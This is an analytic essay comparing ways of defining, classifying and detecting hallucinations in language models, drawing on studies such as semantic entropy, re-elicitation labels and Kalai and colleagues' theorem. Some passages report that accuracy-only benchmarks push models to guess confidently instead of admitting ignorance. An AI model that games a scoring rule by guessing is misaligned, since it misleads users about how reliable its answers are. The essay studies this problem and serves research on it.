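Pantsar and Fabry ask what we would lose if we dropped the metaphors and called such outputs "inaccurate" or "wrong". We could explain the outputs almost as well, but we would still need a way to describe a summary that adds a true statement the original didn't contain. Engineers have developed several classifications for such purposes, and an example from Huang and colleagues shows how much these can differ. A user asks for a summary of a passage that says the Nile originates in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the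 model outputs that it originates from "the mountain ranges of central Africa".

The oldest of these classifications compares the output with its source. A hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can't verify it. The Nile sentence seems extrinsic, because a region can contain both lakes and mountains, so mountain ranges don't contradict the Great Lakes region. Huang and colleagues also give a stricter definition, under which a hallucination is extrinsic only if neither the source nor any external reference can verify it. The Nile's most distant headstreams rise in the highlands of Rwanda and Burundi, so an atlas would largely support the sentence, and it might not be a hallucination under the stricter definition.

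Huang and colleagues replaced this classification because people use chatbots for much more than summarising, and most of the errors are about facts. They distinguish hallucinations of factuality, which conflict with the world or can't be verified, from hallucinations of faithfulness, which depart from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the output's own logic. Crediting Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone is an error of factuality, while deriving 2x = 8 and then concluding that x = 3 is an error of faithfulness.

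They count the Nile sentence as unfaithful to the supplied passage even if it is true. They also count "The capital of France is Paris" as a hallucination when the user had asked for a Spanish translation of the question. This output is true and contains nothing invented, so "hallucination" here no longer implies imagining things and just means failing to do the task.

### Eleven kinds of failure

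Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, divide factuality and faithfulness further, into eleven categories:

| Group | Category | What is wrong with the output |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Task type inconsistency | It performs a different kind of task |
| Faithfulness | Task requirement inconsistency | It has the wrong format, length, subject or tone |
| Faithfulness | Contradiction with input content | It conflicts with the supplied text |
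| Faithfulness | Baseless information | It adds unsupported claims when it should keep to the supplied text |
| Faithfulness | Information omission | It leaves out details that the task requires |
| Faithfulness | Contradiction within output content | It contradicts itself or reasons badly |
| Faithfulness | Structural incoherence | It is repetitive or disjointed |
| Factuality | Factual recall error | It gets a fact wrong because the model failed to recall it |
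| Factuality | Factual inference error | It confuses or misinterprets facts, such as cause and effect |
| Factuality | Fabricated entity | It introduces something that doesn't exist |
| Factuality | Fictional attribution | It makes unverifiable claims about something real |

The Nile sentence counts as a contradiction with the input if "mountains" rules out "lakes", and as baseless information if it doesn't. Guinzburg's case is harder to classify because the invented line about Instagram fits only part of Xu and colleagues' account of fictional attribution. They give made-up quotations as an example, but they reserve the category for claims that no reliable source can confirm or disprove, and anyone can disprove this one by reading the essay.

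Most of the categories only describe the text, but calling something a factual recall error also attributes it to a cause, the model's failure to recall something. Xu and colleagues illustrate this category with a list of pretrained language models that correctly includes BERT and GPT-2 but also includes TF-IDF, a formula for weighting words. A reader can see that TF-IDF doesn't belong, but can't tell whether the model failed to recall what TF-IDF is or made a bad inference from what it did recall. Xu and colleagues created their examples by having GPT-4o alter correct answers to fit each definition, so these "recall errors" came from an instruction to make an error.

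To build a test set, two of the researchers judged whether each altered answer fitted its intended category. They agreed 80.56 per cent of the time, although judging one proposed label is easier than choosing among eleven. A model that Xu and colleagues trained on the examples correctly judged whether an answer contained a hallucination 89.1 per cent of the time. It did much worse on recall and inference errors, scoring 35.9 and 26.87 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms. It often labelled these answers correct, apparently because it lacked the relevant knowledge, and it confused the two categories with each other.

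### What a reliable person could have concluded

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, replace the categories with one condition. Let h be a user's situation, including what she already knows and wants to find out. P_AI(h) is the set of propositions that someone could take from the model's output, and P_human(h) is the set that a suitably idealised person could draw from reliable content. The model avoids hallucination when

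P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

The idealised person must have been able to conclude everything in the output. Floridi and colleagues call this entailment. If a user asks what photosynthesis needs and the model answers "light and carbon dioxide", the condition holds even though water is missing. Xu and colleagues could count the same answer as an omission if the task called for a complete list. A model that refused every question would also satisfy the condition, and so never hallucinate, because a refusal expresses no propositions and the empty set is a subset of every set.

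Whether the Nile sentence is a hallucination depends on what the idealised person may consult. If she has only the supplied passage, she can't conclude that the river rises in mountains, so the sentence is a hallucination. If she also has a good atlas, it may be sound.

A lucky guess causes a different problem. Suppose a model with no information about Kalai's dissertation happens to output the correct title. The idealised person could have looked it up, so the formula counts the answer as sound. But Floridi and colleagues also describe hallucinations as outputs that the evidence available to the system doesn't warrant, and by that standard the guess is a hallucination. The formula misses this because it compares the answer with what a person could have found out and ignores whether the model had grounds for it.

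The formula also applies to an output only after a reader has interpreted it. If both readings of "9.11 is greater than 9.9" count as plausible in a conversation about decimals, the output fails, even if one could argue that the reader misunderstood it. Ambiguous questions raise a similar difficulty, because several situations can lead to the same prompt. To be safe in all of them, a model should output only what belongs to

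⋂ P_human(h), taken over every situation h that could lead to the prompt

If the question "Which is greater, 9.9 or 9.11?" might have come from either a schoolteacher or a programmer, the model could safely answer that 9.9 is the greater decimal number and 9.11 is the later software version.

Floridi and colleagues' definition of hallucination doesn't establish their conclusion that hallucinations are built into the architecture of language models and aren't mere bugs. They list several sources of error, including the tokeniser, the training data, an unclear prompt, random sampling and the reader's interpretation. A single condition can cover all of these because it leaves out the cause, so we can't tell from a violation whether the architecture was responsible.

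### What a classification is for

In 2023 a lawyer who had used ChatGPT for research filed a brief that cited nonexistent cases. A judge reading the brief needs only a description such as "the cases are invented", which means the same thing as Xu and colleagues' "fabricated entity".

An engineer who wants to stop a model from inventing legal citations has to work out why it does so. If the model lacked information about the relevant cases, access to a legal database might help. If it had learned to guess because its training never penalised guesses, changing how developers score its answers would be a better remedy. The invented citations could look the same either way, so the engineer would have to experiment on the model to find out which remedy it needs.

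Who is responsible for an error is a separate question. Hicks and colleagues worry that "hallucination" makes chatbots sound like agents and so shifts blame away from the people who build and use them. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that companies like the word because it makes a weakness in their products less obvious, though they offer no direct evidence of this. But "bullshit" also suggests an agent who deserves blame. The lawyer's fault depends on whether he should have looked up the cases before citing them, and OpenAI's depends partly on what it had told users about ChatGPT's reliability.

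## Which tests tell one kind of error from another?

The text of an invented citation doesn't show why a model produced it, but an engineer can ask the question again and compare the answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn, so all three dates are wrong, and the differences between them suggest that the model was guessing. If it had answered 15 June every time, they would have needed another test, because a model can also repeat a mistake consistently.

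### One question, four labels

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classify errors by what happens when someone asks again. They reserve "hallucination" for confident wrong answers, and count an answer as confident if it doesn't express uncertainty. They then change the wording of the question, the instruction that goes with it or the way of sampling tokens, without adding information. They call this re-elicitation. Each question gets one of four labels, which can differ from model to model:

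| Label | Answer to the original prompt | Answers under all the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | Right | Not considered |
| Semantic illusion | Not right | At least one is right |
| Expressed uncertainty | Not right | None is right, but at least one is uncertain |
| Confabulation | Wrong | All are wrong and none is uncertain |

Suppose DeepSeek wrongly answers 3 July when first asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. If it gives the right date for the paraphrase "On what day was Adam Kalai born?", the question counts as a semantic illusion, and Kim and colleagues infer that the model had access to the date but failed to use it. If it never gives the right date but answers one paraphrase with "I don't know", the question counts as expressed uncertainty. If it gives a wrong date every time, the question counts as a confabulation, whether or not the wrong dates match, and the model probably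 lacks the date or can't retrieve it.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. This "Moses illusion" is a good example of an error despite knowledge, but the test could count it as confabulation, because a paraphrase that adds no hints still mentions Moses and someone might answer "two" every time. Asking "Who built the ark?" would show that they know about Noah, but it is a different question rather than a paraphrase.

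Models also tend to accept what a question takes for granted. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measured how accurately models handled false claims in questions that presupposed them to different degrees, from level 0 to level 4. Without reasoning, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B fell from 72.7 per cent at level 0 to 15.5 per cent at level 4. Even with reasoning, Qwen 3 8B's accuracy fell from 80 to 55.2 per cent. A model that rejects a claim at level 0 and accepts it at level 4 evidently has the relevant knowledge. But its error is a semantic illusion only if the two questions are equivalent, and they hardly are, since only the level 4 question conveys that the claim is true.

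### How stable are the labels?

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia questions with short, unambiguous answers. They used AI to write 30 paraphrases of each question, then checked them. Three instructions asked for the answer and nothing else, and a fourth added, "If uncertain, say: I don't know." Of the five sampling methods, one always took the most probable token, and the other four combined lower or higher randomness with a narrower or wider choice of likely tokens. This made 450 conditions per question with the first three instructions and 600 with all four.

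With only the first three instructions, 62 per cent of the models' errors were semantic illusions, 36 per cent were confabulations and 2 per cent were expressions of uncertainty. With the fourth added, confabulations fell to 4 per cent and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32 per cent, while the share of semantic illusions barely changed.

Labels from ten paraphrases nearly matched those from all thirty, with Cohen's kappa reaching about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sampling method also had little effect on the labels. Llama's wording was identical across conditions only 34 per cent of the time, but its labels agreed 85 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend about ten paraphrases with little or no randomness in sampling.

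The paper calls its labels "diagnostics, not intrinsic model properties". A larger set of prompts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, because one of the new prompts may get the right answer. The reverse can't happen, because a right answer already observed stays on the record. The share of confabulations is therefore only an upper limit on how much knowledge is inaccessible.

This upper limit may be well above the true figure, because none of the instructions asked the model to reason first and three allowed only the answer. When Calderon and colleagues let models reason first, the models recovered a substantial share of the facts they had failed to recall. "Think before you answer" adds no information about Kalai's birthday, so it seems a fair way to ask again, and some of Kim and colleagues' confabulations would probably no longer count as confabulations if models were asked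 this way. Kim and colleagues would not accept the Wikipedia passages that Calderon and colleagues used to test whether a model had stored a fact, because the passages add information. A fact can therefore count as stored on one test and inaccessible on the other.

A right answer doesn't prove knowledge either. Suppose a model has no idea when Kalai was born and picks one of 365 dates at random each time. The chance of at least one correct date in n attempts is

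1 − (364/365)ⁿ

which is about 3 per cent for ten attempts, 8 per cent for thirty and 71 per cent for 450. Real models don't guess this evenly, but the more often anyone asks, the more lucky guesses will count as semantic illusions. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17 per cent of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13 per cent. That is far too often for random guesses at a birthday, but not for guesses among six or eight likely candidates. It would be safer to require more right answers than guessing would produce.

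### What fourteen methods catch

Kim and colleagues then tried out fourteen published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods saw only the original questions, never the paraphrases or the labels. Seven of them estimate the model's uncertainty, and their average results were:

| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, answer-only instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
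| Missed, with "I don't know" allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, answer-only instructions | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Corrected, with "I don't know" allowed | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The methods differ so much that these averages are rough guides, with a standard deviation between 21 and 34 percentage points for missed errors. The gap in correction is much clearer. Only methods that supply outside knowledge corrected confabulations at a meaningful rate, about 20 per cent, and even they corrected semantic illusions more often. Kim and colleagues suggest that the supplied material often lacks the fact needed to correct the error.

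The best method depended on the kind of error. Methods that rely on an answer's wording were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations, which express no doubt. Among uncertainty-based methods, those that use the model's internal states were best at detecting confabulations. Methods that compare several answers were best at correcting semantic illusions.

One might object that the gap in correction follows from the definitions, since a confabulation is defined as an error that no prompt corrects. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in methods that don't use paraphrases. This answers only part of the objection, because they selected semantic illusions where the model had given at least one right answer in many attempts, and confabulations where it had given none. Almost anything that disturbs a model's answer, even drawing a new one at random,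 should therefore correct semantic illusions more often than confabulations.

They also conclude that detectors mostly pick up expressed uncertainty, which they don't define as hallucination. The seven detectors gave their highest average scores to questions labelled as expressed uncertainty, 0.61 with the answer-only instructions and 0.57 with the fourth instruction added. However, only 2 per cent of the questions had this label with the answer-only instructions, so the 0.61 average is based on few cases. With the fourth instruction, most of the questions with this label had previously been labelled confabulations, which means that the model had answered the original prompt with a confident falsehood. A single "I don't know" in another response changed the label. A detector is right to flag the original answer, even though the question no longer counts as a hallucination.

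Few researchers separate these categories. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 that deal with text and have "hallucination" in the title. Of these, 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error, 40 per cent as any factual error, 21 per cent as a departure from a source and 4 per cent as inconsistency. In a survey of 24 first authors of such papers, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Nineteen said one of the most important questions is whether a model lacks knowledge or misapplies it. Yet most of the papers that recommended adding outside knowledge had not tried rephrasing the question.

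The survey is small, but the audit's basic finding seems sound. One figure is misleading, though. Kim and colleagues write that 77 per cent of methods treat uncertainty and hallucination alike or use one as a proxy for the other. Only 11 per cent of the papers are in the "proxy" group, and the other 66 per cent include papers that the researchers had already set aside for defining hallucination as unfaithfulness or inconsistency.

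### Ten answers and three meanings

Detecting an error is harder when nobody knows the right answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by measuring how much a model's answers differ in meaning:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer to "What is the capital of France?" Another language model makes these judgements.
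3. Work out the share p of the answers in each group, and compute −Σ p ln p over the groups.

Suppose someone asks a model where Oasis played its first gig. Six answers name the Boardwalk in various wordings, three name the Haçienda, and one names the Apollo. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all differed in meaning. This version only counts answers, but when the model's probabilities are available, Farquhar and colleagues use them to weight the groups.

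In tests on 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 79 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50 per cent. Ordinary entropy, which treats every difference in wording as a different answer, did so 69 per cent of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues call the errors they are looking for confabulations, by which they mean answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right form of a protein and sometimes the wrong one, though the instructions were identical. Kim and colleagues use the word very differently, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers:

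| What the model does | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, then right on some attempts | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Gives a different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Gives the same wrong answer each time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

Semantic entropy misses errors like those in the last row, because the entropy of ten identical answers is 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this and mentioned common misconceptions in the training text as one source of such errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12 per cent of one Llama model's hallucinations on a set of reading questions were identical in all ten samples. These errors look the most reliable to anyone who checks an answer by asking twice.

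*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that a high semantic entropy score indicates that a model is uncertain, but not whether it lacked the fact or failed to retrieve it. The method's success also varies with the test. *BEACON* (2026) reports that, on its benchmark, semantic entropy alone gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the best run of a method that combines it with thirty other measures. This comparison comes from the combined method's developers, so it may favour their system.

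### States that mark a name as familiar

Tests that only compare answers can't distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that consistently fails to use it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) call the first kind of error HK−, where the right answer isn't in the model's parameters, and the second HK+, where the model has the knowledge but still answers wrongly. They found HK+ errors in all the models and datasets they studied, and showed that separating the two kinds helps in choosing a remedy. Different models also went wrong on different examples, so hallucinations collected from one model may be a poor guide to another's.

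Models also differ in how often they confabulate rather than express uncertainty when they lack the facts. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people of varying prominence. Some models often answered "unknown" for obscure people, while others never did and always produced a confident biography.

A model may have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's vectors that separate athletes, films and other things it can recall facts about from those it can't. Changing the model's activity along these directions could make it refuse questions about familiar things, or invent details about unfamiliar ones when it would otherwise have refused. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the directions also affected refusals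 in the chat model, so the later training apparently used an existing mechanism.

A direction can also detect an unknown name without stopping the model from inventing an answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated fake entities from real ones. But when asked "Capital of Norlandia?", the model gave about 99 per cent probability to "Nor", the start of the fake country's name. The part of the vector unrelated to detection was typically twelve times as large as the detecting part, and much of it copied the name. The detecting direction also lowered the probability of words that begin a refusal, which pushed the model towards making something up.

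These two results can both be true, since different directions in different models may distinguish the same names and have different effects. But the newer one shows that detecting the difference between real and fake countries inside a model isn't enough to identify what the model uses to decide whether to answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) proposes a circuit for that decision, but finding one circuit doesn't rule out others, because many can fit the same behaviour.

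A model's familiarity with a name also doesn't show that it has learned a particular fact about that person. Its training data may include a great deal about Adam Kalai's research but not his birthday, and a strong signal of familiarity could then make it more likely to guess. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, those states should help detect inventions about Norlandia but not the Moses illusion, in which someone recalls a genuine fact about the ark and uses it to answer a faulty question.

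### Facts that appear once

A model that doesn't know an answer could avoid error by declining to give one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extends the explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* of why models guess instead. It first shows that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors.

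Let V be the set of valid statements, E the set of errors and p̂(x) the probability that the model produces x. We can turn the model into a judge by calling x valid whenever p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then we test the judge on a mixture in which half the statements come from an error-free training text and half are errors chosen at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

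rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, compares how often the model and the training text produce statements above the threshold, and it should be small after pre-training.

Suppose the only statements are the 365 possible claims about Kalai's birthday, and the model has no information about which is valid. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. This wrongly rejects the valid date, which makes up half the test, so the judge's error rate is 50 per cent. Here δ is 0, because no date is above the threshold. The theorem then puts the rate of generated errors at no less than 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 per cent. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726 per cent.

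The inequality holds because a judge can fail in two ways, and both involve errors in the model's output. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error enough probability to produce it fairly often. If the judge rejects valid statements, the model gives them too little probability, and when valid statements are few compared with errors, most of the remaining probability goes to errors.

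Kalai and colleagues also link errors to how often a fact appears in the training text. In a simplified setting, a pre-trained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the text repeats them often. Kalai and colleagues base the proof on the Good–Turing estimate, which predicts how often something new will turn up. If a fifth of the birds in a sample belong to species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a one in five chance of belonging to a new species.

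Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give that answer no more credit than a wrong one. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can decline more often when the penalty for a wrong answer is larger.

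They also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether the two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they weren't. The safeguard reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

### How much the statistics explain

The theorem about generating and judging covers pre-trained models whose probabilities match the training text. Kalai and colleagues accept that later training should break this match, so the theorem doesn't show that errors are unavoidable in a finished chatbot. In its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

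Some direct evidence supports the claim about incentives. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without much loss in performance, particularly in larger models. Kim and colleagues' fourth instruction, which invited models to admit ignorance, also offers some support. With it, most cases labeled confabulation became cases labeled expressed uncertainty. But one admission in hundreds of answers was enough for the new label, so this doesn't show that the models usually admitted ignorance. DeepSeek gave three dates for Kalai's birthday despite a similar invitation. Benchmarks do reward guessing, but that alone doesn't show how much of today's guessing they have caused.

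The account based on facts that appear only once in training also explains ignorance better than it explains failures of recall. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro often failed to recall rare facts it had stored. Errors are more likely on rare facts in both accounts, but time to reason may be enough for a model to recall a stored fact, while it needs a source for one it never learned.

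A philosopher might object that the mathematics takes truth for granted. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala contains no semantic notion of truth. In that framework, a fact is whatever can occur in the documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it can produce statements that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even true ones. The later theorem uses a more natural division into valid statements and errors, but somebody has to make that division before the theorem applies. This is meant to avoid disputes over definitions, which is reasonable for a theorem about error rates, but it leaves open how to sort sentences that readers interpret differently.

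### Who decides that two sentences mean the same?

All the tests that repeat a question depend on judgements of meaning. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that theories of meaning are contested, but think we can often set the disputes aside in a particular application. One of their examples shows how a judgement can go wrong. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The first answer doesn't entail the second, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. The entropy of that grouping is 0.64, but if only the year matters, all three answers belong in one group and the entropy is 0.

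The Oasis example is just as sensitive. Suppose three of the six answers naming the Boardwalk add that it was in Manchester. A strict judge might put these in a separate group, raising the entropy from 0.90 to 1.31. A lenient judge who cared only whether the answer was the Boardwalk would combine the other four answers, lowering the entropy from 0.90 to 0.67. The judge can also differ between versions of the method. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, keeps the formula for semantic entropy but uses a different model to decide which answers entail each other.

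A mistake can more easily change one of Kim and colleagues' labels from confabulation to semantic illusion than the reverse. A grader has to accept only one wrong answer to cause this change. If she does so once in a hundred answers, at random, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 10 per cent in ten answers and 99 per cent in 450. One faulty paraphrase that gives the answer away could have the same effect. Gemma typically got about five of the thirty paraphrases of a semantic illusion right, so a stricter grader would have to reject all five to change the label to confabulation.

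To guard against faulty paraphrases, Kim and colleagues measured how much a new wording raised the probability of the correct answer. The average change was near zero, which is good evidence that the paraphrases don't generally contain hints. It is weaker evidence about the few that produced a right answer, because the average could be near zero even if a few paraphrases had a large effect.

Disagreement over what single words refer to wouldn't affect any of these results. If we swap what "Madrid" and "Paris" refer to throughout the questions and answers, and adjust the meaning of "capital of" to match, equivalent sentences stay equivalent and right answers stay right, so the labels and the entropy don't change. They can change only if judges disagree about whole sentences, such as whether "1998" answers the question about BSkyB. The most serious disagreements are about what the original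 question meant. Someone who takes "Which is greater, 9.9 or 9.11?" to be about software versions will mark "9.11" as correct and have no error to classify.
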